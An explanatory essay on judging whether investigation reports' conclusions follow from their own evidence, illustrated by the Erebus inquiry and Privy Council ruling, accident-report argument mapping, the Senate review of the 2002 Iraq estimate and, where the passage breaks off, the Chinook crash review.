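# Testing whether an audit's or investigation's conclusions follow from its own evidence

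## What it means for a conclusion to follow from the evidence

Audits and investigations are organised attempts to establish whether something is in order, or why something went wrong. Accountants audit a company's books, safety boards investigate air crashes, governments appoint commissions of inquiry after disasters, and AI developers assess how dangerous their own models might be. Other people act on the resulting reports when they ground aircraft, dismiss managers or put a product on sale. People checking a report usually start with its facts, but they can also take the facts as given and ask whether the conclusions follow from them. This second check is useful because investigators can gather sound evidence and still draw a conclusion that it does not support.

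### The parts of a report

Most reports have the same layers, though not always under the same headings. The first is the evidence, which consists of the records, measurements, test results and testimony on which the report relies. Findings are statements of fact that the investigators establish from the evidence, such as "the valve was closed at 14:05". In the analysis, the investigators weigh the findings against each other and explain what they think the findings mean. Conclusions are what they infer from the findings, such as a cause, a fault, a rating or a judgement that something is safe. Recommendations come last. They also need premises about cost and feasibility, so a recommendation can be sensible even if the conclusion before it fails.

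The step from a finding to a conclusion needs a warrant, which is the reason why the evidence counts in favour of the conclusion. Reports often leave it out. Suppose a valve was closed, a tank overflowed, and the investigators conclude that the closed valve caused the overflow. Their warrant is that the valve was the tank's only outlet, and their reasoning works only if that is true. Engineers at the plant may find this too obvious to write down, and an outside reader may not notice that it is missing. A drawing that shows a second outlet would raise a defeater, a specific doubt that, if correct, breaks a step in the argument or shows its conclusion to be false.

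Lawyers use "finding" more loosely, for both facts that a witness saw and facts that a judge inferred. A text on tribunals from LAG, a British legal publisher, says that inferences are also called secondary facts, and that an inference must be reached by reasoning from one fact to another; anything else is speculation. Below, an inferred fact of that kind counts as a conclusion, even where the judge called it a "finding".

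### Three questions about any report

People who argue about a report often confuse three questions: whether its facts are right, whether the inquiry was thorough, and whether the conclusion follows from the findings. Checking the facts requires going back to the evidence, such as by reading the original log, repeating the measurement, or interviewing the witness again. Judging thoroughness requires knowing what the investigators could have examined but did not, which a reader can rarely learn from their report. The third question is the only one a reader can test using just the report and enough knowledge of the subject to supply the warrants it leaves out.

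A small exception arises when two findings in the same report contradict each other. The reader then knows that at least one is wrong, but usually can't tell which from the text alone.

The third question is also easy to confuse with whether the investigators believed their conclusion. *What Makes Evidence Sufficient?* (2023), an article on American evidence law, separates the descriptive question of what a jury decided from the evaluative question of whether the evidence was strong enough to justify that decision. Reviewing a report's reasoning is evaluative, so how convinced the investigators were has no bearing on it.

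### Why support comes in degrees

A few conclusions follow with certainty. If inspectors tested forty fire doors and nine failed, then thirty-one passed. But people commission reports to reach conclusions that go beyond the findings, such as that the contractor cut corners or that the untested doors are faulty too. The evidence makes these conclusions more or less probable and leaves other explanations open.

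How much more probable depends on a comparison. Evidence favours a conclusion to the extent that one would expect it more if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the exact form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Before examining the toaster after a kitchen fire, an investigator thinks there is a one in five chance that it started the fire, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then finds electrical arc marks on its cord. Suppose (the figures are invented) that such marks appear in 80% of fires that start in a toaster and 40% of fires that start elsewhere and spread to one. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the odds double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises from one in five to one in three. The marks are evidence that the toaster started the fire, but they are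 not enough to conclude that it did. If they were equally common in both kinds of fire, the ratio would be 1 and finding them would not change the probability. Investigators seldom have figures like these, but they can make the same comparison without them.

The standard of proof sets how probable the evidence must make a given conclusion before the investigator may state it. A conclusion that the report's evidence does not establish is unsupported, whether or not it is true. Supported and unsupported conclusions can each be true or false, as four versions of the same fire show. In each version, the investigator concludes that the toaster started it.

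| | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is not true |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The burning is deepest at the toaster, a neighbour saw flames come out of it, and the investigator has excluded every other source of heat. The toaster did start the fire. | The investigator has the same evidence. What the neighbour saw was a burning cloth that someone had dropped on the toaster. |
| **Unsupported** | The investigator notes only that the toaster was old. It did start the fire. | The investigator notes only that the toaster was old. A cigarette in the bin started the fire. |

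A reader who has only the report can work out whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the conclusion is true. Showing that a conclusion is unsupported doesn't show that it is false, so a critic who wants to claim that it is false needs evidence of her own. Nor can a report be defended on the grounds that its conclusion turned out to be true. If a report blames a toaster for a fire and cites only the toaster's age, it is a bad report even if the toaster did cause the fire, and anyone who relied on it was lucky. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with a conclusion while judging the evidence for it inadequate.

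### The legal test: Mahon v Air New Zealand

Courts have had to decide when an official conclusion has any support at all. A leading case arose from the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand DC-10, which struck Mount Erebus on a sightseeing flight to Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The government appointed Peter Mahon, a High Court judge, to hold a royal commission of inquiry. The airline had briefed the captain on a route over the ice of McMurdo Sound, well to the west of the mountain, but then issued coordinates for the aircraft's computer that led directly over the mountain, and nobody told the crew.

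Mahon also wrote, in paragraph 377 of his report, that the airline's witnesses had followed a "pre-determined plan of deception" and that he had listened to "an orchestrated litany of lies". He ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry. The New Zealand Court of Appeal set that order aside, and Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal. The Privy Council dismissed his appeal on 20 October 1983 in *Peter Thomas Mahon Appellant and Air New Zealand Ltd. and Others Respondents*, usually cited as Mahon v Air New Zealand [1984] AC 808.

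They applied two rules of natural justice, which the Christchurch newspaper The Press set out two days later in *'Rules of natural justice'* (1983). First, an investigator must base a finding on evidence that has some probative value, meaning it tends logically to support the finding. Second, the investigator must listen fairly to contrary evidence and argument from anyone whose career or reputation the finding might damage, including what that person would have wanted to put forward had they known of the risk. *Privy Council Judgement*, on the disaster website erebus.co.nz, adds to the first rule that the finding must not contradict itself. The first rule is the legal form of the third question above. The second concerns how the investigator ran the inquiry, so a reader would need more than the report to check whether it was followed.

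Mahon's counsel based the accusation on three matters. NZPA's *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal*, a long news agency account of the judgment, reports the judges' answer to each.

One charge was that the chief executive had ordered the destruction of all documents that would disclose the mistake over the coordinates. The judges called this "quite the most serious charge of deception" in the report, and held that no material of any probative value showed that a plan of this kind existed. An order to destroy papers is different from a plan to hide the truth from an inquiry, and concluding that there was such a plan requires evidence of purpose.

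Mahon had also concluded that the airline's management deliberately adopted the waypoint in McMurdo Sound and then concealed having done so. The president of the Court of Appeal had already pointed out inconsistencies in his reasoning, and the Privy Council agreed that it was self-contradictory. NZPA quotes the judges as saying that once Mahon had a "fixed conviction" that the choice was deliberate, he would inevitably reject as false all the evidence that conflicted with it. This is circular, because the conclusion is used to discredit the witnesses who deny it, and their discredited denials then look like further proof of a conspiracy.

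As well as examining the reasons Mahon gave, the judges searched the testimony for anything else that could support his inference. They did not weigh how reliable the testimony was, which made the test generous to Mahon, and they still found nothing. A reader could see from the report alone that his stated reasoning failed, but showing that no better reasoning was available required the record of the hearings.

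The remaining matter is the most instructive because Mahon was right that witnesses had lied, but their lies did not point to a conspiracy. Several executive pilots had denied knowing that the sightseeing flights went below 6,000 feet. The judges accepted without reservation that Mahon was entitled to treat this testimony as false, but held that it could not be part of a plan to conceal the airline's blunders, because flying low in clear weather was not a blunder. Mahon's own report had commended the practice as lawful and preferable to a 6,000-foot minimum. The only minimum altitude relevant to the crash was the 16,000 feet needed to pass safely over Erebus, and nobody could rationally have insisted on that height for sightseeing flights whose pilots were free to steer around the mountain. The low flights had also received publicity, so witnesses who hoped to deceive an inquiry by denying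 them were, in the judges' words, "singularly naive".

Mahon and his counsel did not accept this treatment of the evidence. His counsel argued, in NZPA's *Strong wording justified—Q.C.*, that paragraph 377 expressed the cumulative effect of the rest of the report, and that a careful reader would have reached the same view. A cumulative argument can be good. In Bayes' rule, three independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by eight, but three with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged. The judges' complaint was closer to the second case, since they held that Mahon's grounds did not bear on a plan at all. Mahon, by then retired, called the ruling "a clumsy patchwork judgment", according to *Lords decline to comment*, a 1984 report in The Press.

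A more specific objection appears on erebus.co.nz. The judges held that a map, exhibit 164, was not probative material for a route down McMurdo Sound. The website describes this decision as curious to a pilot's eye, whatever its legal merits. The disagreement exposes a difficulty with the test. Whether a document tends to support a conclusion depends on a warrant, here the way airlines and crews use such maps, and people from different trades may supply different warrants for the same document.

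### What the ruling left standing

The courts were never asked to decide the cause of the crash, and erebus.co.nz's *Court of Appeal Judgement* stresses that the review could not extend to it. The airline did not challenge Mahon's conclusions on the cause, but that is weaker support than a court confirming them. Still, the Privy Council judges went out of their way to praise his "brilliant and painstaking investigative work" and wrote that the airline's "appalling blunders and deficiencies" had caused the 257 deaths.

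Mahon's accusation of conspiracy could fail without invalidating his account of the cause. The judges described the accusation as "collateral but not essential" to the questions that the government had asked him to answer. His account of the briefing, the changed coordinates and the uninformed crew did not depend on anyone having lied about it afterwards. If it had, the account would have failed along with the accusation.

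The judges blamed the failure on the deadline, not on dishonesty or incompetence. Mahon had little more than four months to investigate in several countries and write his report. *‘Rules of natural justice’* describes how the airline's evidence came out piecemeal as a result, and how this influenced his view of the stance its management had taken. erebus.co.nz's *Legal process* records that he had decided to retire after the Court of Appeal's decision, which he believed had destroyed his credibility as a judge.

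The test requires only some supporting material and reasoning that does not contradict itself, and it leaves the weighing of witnesses to the investigator. A conclusion can pass it and still fall well short of the standard of proof that an investigator should apply. Even so, the test was fairly new in 1983. In *Peters v Davison* (1998), the New Zealand Court of Appeal noted that before that year courts had given very limited recognition to a lack of probative evidence as a breach of natural justice. It also recalled that courts had hesitated to review inquiries because a commission's findings are, in law, only expressions of opinion, however much they damage a reputation.

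The conclusion in that later case had a different weakness. A commission under Sir Ronald Davison had examined whether New Zealand's tax department and Serious Fraud Office had dealt competently with a set of tax-haven deals. In one of them, a group of companies paid about $2 million in tax to the Cook Islands government, got $1.95 million back through a sister company, and claimed the whole payment as a credit against New Zealand tax. The commission found no fraud, evasion or avoidance in this, and reasoned that officials who had not acted against it could not have been incompetent.

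The New Zealand Court of Appeal allowed a challenge by the politician Winston Peters to go to trial because the commission had arguably misread the tax law. The commission had itself set out how the money moved. The doubt was about the warrant, a reading of the statute under which the companies had no duty to disclose the repayment. If that reading was wrong, the conclusion about the officials lost its support, though they might still have been competent. The tax department had regarded the deal as avoidance, but it took no action because the company that had claimed the credit no longer existed by the time the department learned the details.

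## Tracing each conclusion back to its evidence

The judges in Mahon's case took a single accusation and asked whether each of the three matters his counsel offered in support of it bore on a plan to deceive. A reader can test every conclusion in a report this way. The work is slow because investigators rarely set out their reasoning in one place.

### The procedure

Most accident reports open with a narrative of events and close with a list of conclusions, and readers have to work out which parts of the narrative support which conclusions. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, describes a method for doing this in *Using CAE Diagrams to Visualise the Arguments in Accident Reports*. CAE stands for Conclusion, Analysis, Evidence. He lists the conclusions, then the lines of analysis that support or weaken each one, then the evidence that bears on each line of analysis,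 noting page numbers as he goes. He then draws a diagram for each conclusion, with solid lines for support and dotted lines for anything that counts against it.

A diagram of this kind records an argument. To test the argument, the reader also has to write out the missing warrants and look for defeaters, which makes five steps:

1. List the conclusions in their exact wording.
2. Under each conclusion, list the analysis that the investigators offer for it, and any that counts against it.
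3. Under each line of analysis, list the evidence, with its page and its source.
4. Wherever the investigators left out the warrant, write it in.
5. Look for defeaters, first elsewhere in the report and then outside it.

The second step is usually the hardest, because few investigators record which inference leads to which conclusion. Working backwards from the conclusion helps. In 1836, the English logician Richard Whately recommended finding the final conclusion, asking on what grounds the author asserts it, and then asking the same about each of those grounds.

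Working backwards also exposes material that a report never connects to its conclusions. Johnson's *Improving Accident Reports* discusses a 1997 collision near the Great Barrier Reef between the bulk carrier River Embley and an Australian patrol boat. The investigators described an "apparent ambiguity" in where the ship's lookout and pilot had first seen the patrol boats' lights, but never explained whether it mattered to their conclusions. They also quoted a collision rule against neglecting the precautions of ordinary seamanship, but didn't say which precaution anyone had neglected, a finding needed to apply the rule.

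### Writing out the warrant

The usual vocabulary for the fourth step comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In one of his examples, a man was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is British. The birthplace is the data and the nationality is the claim, which is Toulmin's word for a conclusion. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British, and the statutes that make this so are its backing. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which marks how strongly the data support the claim. The rebuttal covers exceptions, such as a man whose parents were both foreigners.

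*Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, by Reed, Walton and Macagno, traces how logicians came to draw arguments as diagrams. In a 1950 textbook, Monroe Beardsley joined reasons to conclusions with arrows, but gave readers no way to ask what justified an arrow. Toulmin made it possible for a critic to question the arrow itself.

A reviewer can find a missing warrant by asking what would have to be true for the evidence to support the conclusion. Several warrants will often link the two, and the fair choice is the weakest one that does. Suppose an auditor finds 5 unsigned invoices in a sample of 40 and concludes that the company's controls are failing. A hostile reader could say the auditor assumed that a single unsigned invoice proves failure, which is easy to refute. The auditor more likely assumed that a working control would not miss one invoice in eight.

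The reasons for a conclusion can work together or separately. If a payment was above the approval limit and no director approved it, someone broke the rules, but neither fact is enough alone. Logicians call such reasons linked, and if one fails, so does the argument. Convergent reasons each give some support independently, so the conclusion may still hold if one fails.

The fifth step draws on the American philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

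Defeaters can have defeaters too. John Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, charted a trial in which the prosecution argued that a man had died of poison because he was apparently healthy and died within three hours of drinking whiskey. He had often suffered from colic, which might have killed him instead. But witnesses had seen leg cramps and clenched teeth, which an expert attributed to strychnine, not colic. However, nobody testified that a post-mortem had found strychnine in the body. A reader who had stopped at the colic would have dismissed the prosecution's case too soon. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, makes this search for defeaters a formal part of the work.

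### A worked example: the fire on the Leonardo da Vinci

On 11 June 1998, a fire broke out in the engine room of the Leonardo da Vinci, a Dutch dredger working off Dampier in Western Australia. It burned a visiting technician's face and left arm and put the ship out of service for three weeks. Johnson used his diagrams to analyse the 21-page report by Australia's Marine Incident Investigation Unit.

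The investigators drew four conclusions about the cause of the fire. The first two columns of the table below come from their report. The investigators did not state their warrants, so a reader has to supply entries like those in the last two columns.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Warrant needed | Doubt to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel sprayed from a shut-off cock on the No. 1 engine's fuel filter onto the hot exhaust and ignited. | The cock's handle and bonnet (the cap that holds its spindle in place) were missing. The spindle lay in the bilge below. | No other leak supplied the fuel. | The same filter had a second, slight leak, which the investigators ruled out as a contributor. |
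| The bonnet had vibrated loose over time and blown off. | The spindle and the body of the cock were undamaged. | A bonnet that broke off would have left damage. | Someone might have loosened it by hand. |
| Removing the handle had removed the part that locked the valve. | The handle was missing. | With its handle on, the cock would have held. | Cocks with handles might also work loose. |
| The crew were lax about maintenance. | Two cocks lacked handles although there were five spare assemblies on board. | The crew knew that the handles were missing and that this mattered, and had time to replace them. | The crew might not have known of any danger. |

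The first conclusion is the strongest. The parts were missing from the right place, and fuel at eight times atmospheric pressure would have sprayed upwards onto the exhaust. Even here, the investigators mixed evidence with inference. In describing their findings on page 12, they also wrote that the missing parts had allowed the spray and that the exhaust had ignited it. They repeated this account as a conclusion on page 18. A reader who took page 12 as independent evidence for page 18 would count the same inference twice.

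The conclusion about laxity needs much more support. The investigators themselves say the handle came off at "some undetermined time", and Johnson points out that they did not explain how they had checked how long the handles were missing. The duration matters because a handle missing for only a day would not suggest neglect, as one missing for a year would.

Under Australian regulations, anyone whose affairs the report materially concerned had a right to see the relevant part and comment on it in writing. This resembles the fair hearing that the Privy Council required in Mahon's case, with the advantage that readers can see the reply. The ship's Chief Engineer used this right to dispute the conclusion about laxity. He wrote that nobody had known a problem was developing in the shut-off cock, so the number of spares on board had nothing to do with complacency.

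His reply undercuts part of the argument and so weakens the conclusion. If the crew did not know that the handle also served as a lock, leaving it off was a smaller lapse than the investigators implied. But he was answering a question about the loose bonnet, while the investigators had complained about the missing handles, which anyone could notice without knowing that a leak was coming. Neither side says how long the handles had been off, which would settle whether the conclusion holds.

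The investigators also criticised the Chief Engineer over the second leak, which came from the lever used to change over the fuel filters. He had recorded it in his workbook seven days before the fire, and his later daily entries noted that it needed new O-rings (rubber seals). Fitting them would have taken about an hour. He judged the leak too minor to stop dredging for, and the investigators reported that the company had reminded him after an earlier stoppage that each hour cost $10,000. They commented that crews should deal with all fuel leaks as soon as practicable.

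The Chief Engineer read this as implying that new O-rings would have prevented the fire, and objected that they belonged to a different assembly. He called it "purely speculative" to suppose that someone changing them would have noticed the loose bonnet. He was right about that inference, though the investigators themselves had written that the leak did not contribute to the fire. The workbook still supports the narrower point that the crew had let a known leak run for a week. Johnson's diagram also includes, in the crew's favor, the fact that the greasers had just finished wiping down the engines, which removed oil that might have spread the fire.

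The conclusions about the burned technician are harder to support. He had boarded the day before. When the lights failed, an electrician led him out through the engine room, and the two lost contact in the dark and smoke. The technician took the only route he knew, and a fireball burned him. The investigators blamed the electrician's choice of route and failure to keep hold of the technician, the lack of a formal safety induction, and exits that were not clearly marked.

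The conclusion about the exits follows only if clear signs would have led the technician out another way, a warrant the investigators did not state. In darkness and smoke, he might not have seen the signs. Johnson raises the same problem with a rival explanation that the investigators hardly considered, the brief blackout before the emergency generator started. Better emergency lighting might have helped, but smoke would have made it less effective too. Johnson draws a double border around boxes that contain his own suppositions, so that readers don't mistake them for the investigators' reasoning.

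The Chief Engineer replied that the technician had received a "familiarisation" session, and that the Australian Maritime Safety Authority should have noticed any poor signage when it inspected the ship. Johnson treats the second remark as an objection to the conclusion about the exits. The objection is weak, since inspectors can miss poor signage, and it reads more like an attempt to share the blame.

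Most importantly, the Chief Engineer added that someone fitted a cover over the fuel filters after the fire so that leaking diesel could no longer spray up onto the exhaust. The investigators left this design change out of the body of their report, although they discussed maintenance in detail. The cover suggests that a better design could have prevented the fire however careless the crew were, which makes the emphasis on the crew look one-sided, but it doesn't refute any of the investigators' conclusions about how the fire started.

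### When the same findings support rival conclusions

The dredger's Chief Engineer disputed the investigators' account. In a second case, the parties agreed on every finding but reached different conclusions. On 13 October 2001, a school bus carrying 27 children and 4 adults entered road works on US Route 6 in Omaha, Nebraska, and met a motorcoach coming the other way. The bus struck the barriers beside a bridge, went over the side and fell about 49 feet into a creek. Three children and one adult died.

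The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed 22 findings. Most of its five members concluded that the probable cause was the Nebraska Department of Roads' failure to correct a hazardous road layout. The vice chairman, Mark Rosenker, accepted the rest of the report but held that the primary cause was the driver's inability to keep the bus in its lane when he saw, or thought he saw, a head-on collision coming. The Board's staff had proposed the same cause.

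Johnson and Holloway, in *A Technique for Showing Causal Arguments in Accident Reports*, linked the numbered findings to each position. Michael Holloway is an engineer at NASA. Their diagrams overlap heavily:

| Findings | Roads department as cause | Driver as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow lanes, misleading sight lines, poor traffic controls, and a road that demanded near-perfect driving (6, 7, 10, 12, 13) | Support | Support |
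| Witnesses disagreed on whether the motorcoach had crossed the centre line (9) | Weakens | Supports |
| Tight tolerances, a speed limit set too high, no site-specific traffic plan, the placing of the lane shift, poor inspections (5, 11, 14, 15, 16) | Support | No link |
| The driver did not know this bus well, and he acted as if he expected a collision (4, 8) | No link | Support |

Five findings support both conclusions, so they can't help a reader choose between them. It's doubtful that Finding 9 can either, because the Board also found that the road would have made the driver think the motorcoach was in his lane whether or not it was. If so, the witnesses' disagreement hardly weakens the case against the department.

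The dispute is about a warrant in the body of the report, where the investigators wrote that if a representative segment of the population has some limitation, highway engineers have a responsibility to design for it. By that principle, the engineers have failed if ordinary drivers can't reliably handle a road. Rosenker answered that the faults in the road "did not preclude the safe operation of vehicles", and pointed to the accident history of the work zone. Johnson and Holloway conclude that the two sides disagreed over whether the hazards had put a representative segment of drivers at risk. Accident rates at comparable road works would have been more useful on that question than another finding about the bus.

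Johnson and Holloway's more detailed diagram includes evidence for both sides. The tapers at the lane shift met the federal manual on traffic control, which supports Rosenker. But the tight curve and 10.5-foot lanes seemed inconsistent with the manual's advice against abrupt changes of layout. Two-way traffic there was also not in the traffic plan, and the department and its general contractor told the investigators that it had "sort of evolved". Johnson and Holloway judge that the balance of argument favours the majority. They add that any other result would have been remarkable, since they used only the official report. Their diagram therefore lacks any evidence that was left out of that report.

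### The Senate review of the Iraq estimate

In 2003 and 2004 a US Senate committee traced conclusions on a far larger scale, and with access to the underlying evidence. It examined the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Such estimates are the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessments. Senators had requested this one in September to inform Congress's debate on military action against Iraq. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks and skipped the usual review by outside experts.

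According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the committee's staff began with some 15,000 pages of assessments and source reporting, and worked out how the analysts had reached each conclusion. Where the staff judged an assessment unsupported, they asked the agencies for more evidence. They then asked for any intelligence that contradicted the estimate. In all, they made almost 100 requests for further material, received over 30,000 pages in reply and interviewed more than 200 people.

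The committee's staff tried to ignore what Americans had learned in Iraq since the invasion until they had finished analysing the earlier evidence. The committee also left the accuracy of the judgments to a later phase, noting that meticulous analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. This kept the question of whether the evidence supported the judgments separate from whether they were true. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq at that point.

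The committee concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". It did find the judgments about ballistic missiles reasonable. It also thought analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq *may* have kept chemical and biological weapons from before the 1991 Gulf War, but they did not have enough information to state that it *has* them.

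A reader can trace one judgment almost all the way from its source to its wording. The estimate stated that Saddam Hussein "probably has stocked at least 100 metric tons" of chemical weapons agents and "possibly as much as 500 metric tons", with "much of it added in the last year". Earlier estimates were lower. In December 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the stockpile at 100 metric tons or less.

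The claim about the last year began with a specific tanker truck, whose presence analysts treated as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they assessed that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons through a site at al Musayyib in the spring of 2002. They then reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical weapons, it must recently have made them, so they concluded that production had resumed and raised the estimate of the stockpile. The committee found no direct intelligence reporting of an increase in stocks.

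Each step rests on an assumption that a reader can question. The truck is a sign of weapons activity only if such trucks seldom appear at sites without weapons. The activity around it indicates a shipment only if there was no more ordinary explanation. The last step, from movement to recent production, is the weakest, because the agencies already believed that Iraq had kept weapons from before 1991, and moving old weapons would have looked the same as moving new ones. In September 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested that unusual munitions transfers that year meant Iraq was distributing chemical weapons ahead of an expected American attack. Iraq could have done that without producing any new weapons.

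The committee called this layering, which means building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given that the steps before it were right. The chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, but an analyst who looked only at the last step would still call its conclusion likely.

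Some officials involved defended the wording. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the committee that it had accepted the passage because its caveats conveyed the uncertainty about the size of the stockpile. An analyst at the State Department thought the 500-ton figure had been calculated "very poorly", but he did not add a dissenting footnote because 100 tons was a long-standing estimate and "up to" 500 seemed plausible. Both defences concern the size of the stockpile, so they don't support the claim that much of it was new, which indicated that the threat was growing.

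The estimate also stated that Iraq "has procured" the chemicals and equipment for limited weapons production. Most of the reports behind this judgment showed only that Iraq had tried to buy chemicals, all of which had legitimate civilian uses. Analysts from several agencies later told the committee's staff that "sought" would have been more accurate.

The committee also found circular reasoning much like Mahon's. Analysts assumed that sources who denied that Iraq had weapons programmes were lying or ignorant, and they attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraq's efforts to hide it. As a result, hardly anything a source or inspector reported could count against the conclusion.

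### What intelligence analysts must now write down

Congress responded with a 2004 law that required standards for intelligence analysis. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of analytic method, and several of them call for authors to do work that a critical reader would otherwise have to do.

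Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a gap in the information, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must support every judgment with relevant information and coherent reasoning. They must also consider plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information, and explain any change from earlier judgments.

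Under these rules, the authors would have had to state the assumption that weapons on the move are newly made, and explain why the estimate of Iraq's stockpile had gone up. The directive also sets a scale for words of likelihood, on which "probably" means 55 to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. "Possibly" is not on the scale, so the phrase about 500 tons would have needed rewriting.

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and it is separate from likelihood. A forecaster with excellent data may say an event has a 50% chance and be highly confident in that figure. The directive forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it did not define the confidence levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have therefore used them inconsistently.

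Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether checkers can apply such rules consistently. In the two experiments reported in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, people used the ICD 203 standards to rate written answers to invented intelligence problems. The ratings were "at least fairly reliable", a technical grade well short of full agreement. They also correlated at least moderately with the judgments of experts who had helped to develop the problems. Basic training improved both reliability and the correlation with expert judgments, but the results also depended on how the researchers combined ratings on separate standards into a single score. The experiments did not test whether better-rated reasoning led to more accurate judgments, and the problems contained all the information needed to solve them, which real intelligence problems seldom do.

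### Labour, judgement and numbers

Mapping takes a lot of work. Johnson found it difficult to fit the argument of the 21-page dredger report onto one sheet of A4, and he expected the 488-page report on the Piper Alpha oil platform fire to need many more sheets. The Senate committee's review took a year. A reader with less time can map only the conclusions that people will act on, starting with those that assign blame or declare something safe. A language model can draft the map, but someone has to check its quotations and links against the text, because an invented link looks just like a real one.

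Two careful readers may map the same text differently. Johnson could have attached the Chief Engineer's objection about the O-rings to either the workbook entry or the investigators' interpretation of it, and he had no rule for choosing. Johnson and Holloway had similar trouble deciding whether some of the Omaha findings belonged with the roads department or the driver. Rewriting the text as neat propositions before mapping it makes the diagram clearer. Johnson had done this in earlier work, as had the developers of Why-Because Analysis, a method for mapping causes. For the dredger, he used exact quotations because a paraphrase can change the investigators' meaning.

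These differences matter less if readers compare their maps. Two people who place an objection differently have usually read the warrant differently, and they can argue about that directly. It is better to treat a single map as a claim about the report, which the report's authors can correct, than as a measurement of it.

Some safety engineers have tried to go further by giving each piece of evidence a confidence score and calculating a total for the conclusion. Holloway and his NASA colleague Patrick Graydon reviewed such proposals and found that they can give implausible results. A simple rule could do this. In one account described by Reed and colleagues, a conclusion's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the independent reasons for it. Two reasons at 60% each would then make the conclusion 120% probable.

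Bayes' rule avoids that error only if the person using it knows how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. In the Leonardo da Vinci case, the same workbook entry supported two criticisms of the crew. Anyone who scored the criticisms separately and combined them as independent would count the entry twice, and could not tell this from the total. Johnson's diagram shows the shared evidence, because the lines from both criticisms run back to the same box.

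## Whether the evidence meets the standard the report had to meet

A reader who has traced a conclusion back to its evidence still has to decide whether that evidence is enough. A law, contract or manual usually sets the standard that investigators have to meet.

Besides the standard of proof, investigators may have to apply an acceptance criterion, which is the value or condition that something must meet to be called safe or compliant. Suppose the acceptance criterion for a lift cable, set by regulation, is that it must hold ten times the lift's full load. If the inspector has tested one strand and calculated the rest, the standard of proof determines how sure she must be of her result. She would be wrong to pass a cable that holds only eight times the load, or one she has hardly tested. The thresholds that AI developers set for dangerous capabilities are also acceptance criteria.

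### The Chinook crash and the RAF's rule

On 2 June 1994, an RAF Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in south-west Scotland. All 29 people on board died. The 25 passengers were police officers, army officers and civil servants who worked on security and intelligence in Northern Ireland.

*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes how little evidence the crash left. The helicopter carried no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, nobody saw it hit the hill, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The most precise information came from the navigation computer's memory.

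When the helicopter was 0.81 nautical miles short of its first waypoint, by the lighthouse on the Mull, someone in the cockpit selected the next one, near Fort William. The new course called for a slight left turn, but the helicopter kept flying towards the high ground. Just before impact its airspeed was 150 knots and it was climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute. At that rate, the crew would have needed almost two minutes to climb from the last recorded height of 468 feet to the area's safety altitude of 2,400 feet. They hit the hill, at 810 feet, about 20 seconds after changing the waypoint.

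A board of inquiry of three RAF officers, led by Wing Commander Andrew Pulford, could not determine a definite cause. The officers proposed three scenarios and judged it most probable that the pilots had chosen too gentle a climb to clear the hill, but they did not find either pilot negligent. Under RAF procedure, their report then went up the chain of command. Air Vice-Marshal John Day and his superior, Air Chief Marshal William Wratten, concluded on the same evidence that both pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree".

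The RAF's Manual of Flight Safety allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The RAF added this rule in 1983, after a working party under Air Commodore D. J. Hine found that aircrew felt blamed for accidents whose causes were not obvious. One senior officer told Hine that crews were staying too long in failing aircraft, trying to solve the problem, because they expected a negligence finding if they ejected.

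Hine's working party had wanted to take accident investigation away from the chain of command altogether. The RAF's commands opposed this, and the strict standard of proof was the main protection that remained. A living pilot accused of negligence could see the evidence, question witnesses and have someone represent him, and any disciplinary hearing would start afresh. A dead pilot had none of these rights, and his family could not appeal.

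### The reviewing officers' argument

Day told Lord Philip's panel that this was the hardest decision of his RAF career, and that he had tried to find a way to avoid it. The argument that he and Wratten made runs as follows:

1. The crew were in control of a working helicopter. They changed the waypoint by hand, and in the last four seconds they pulled the nose up sharply at full power.
2. They were in cloud, or about to enter it. Witnesses on the Mull, including lighthouse keepers, were in fog, and Wratten took the cloud to cover everything above about 300 feet.
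3. In those conditions the rules required the pilots to slow down and turn away, or to climb to safety altitude as fast as they could.
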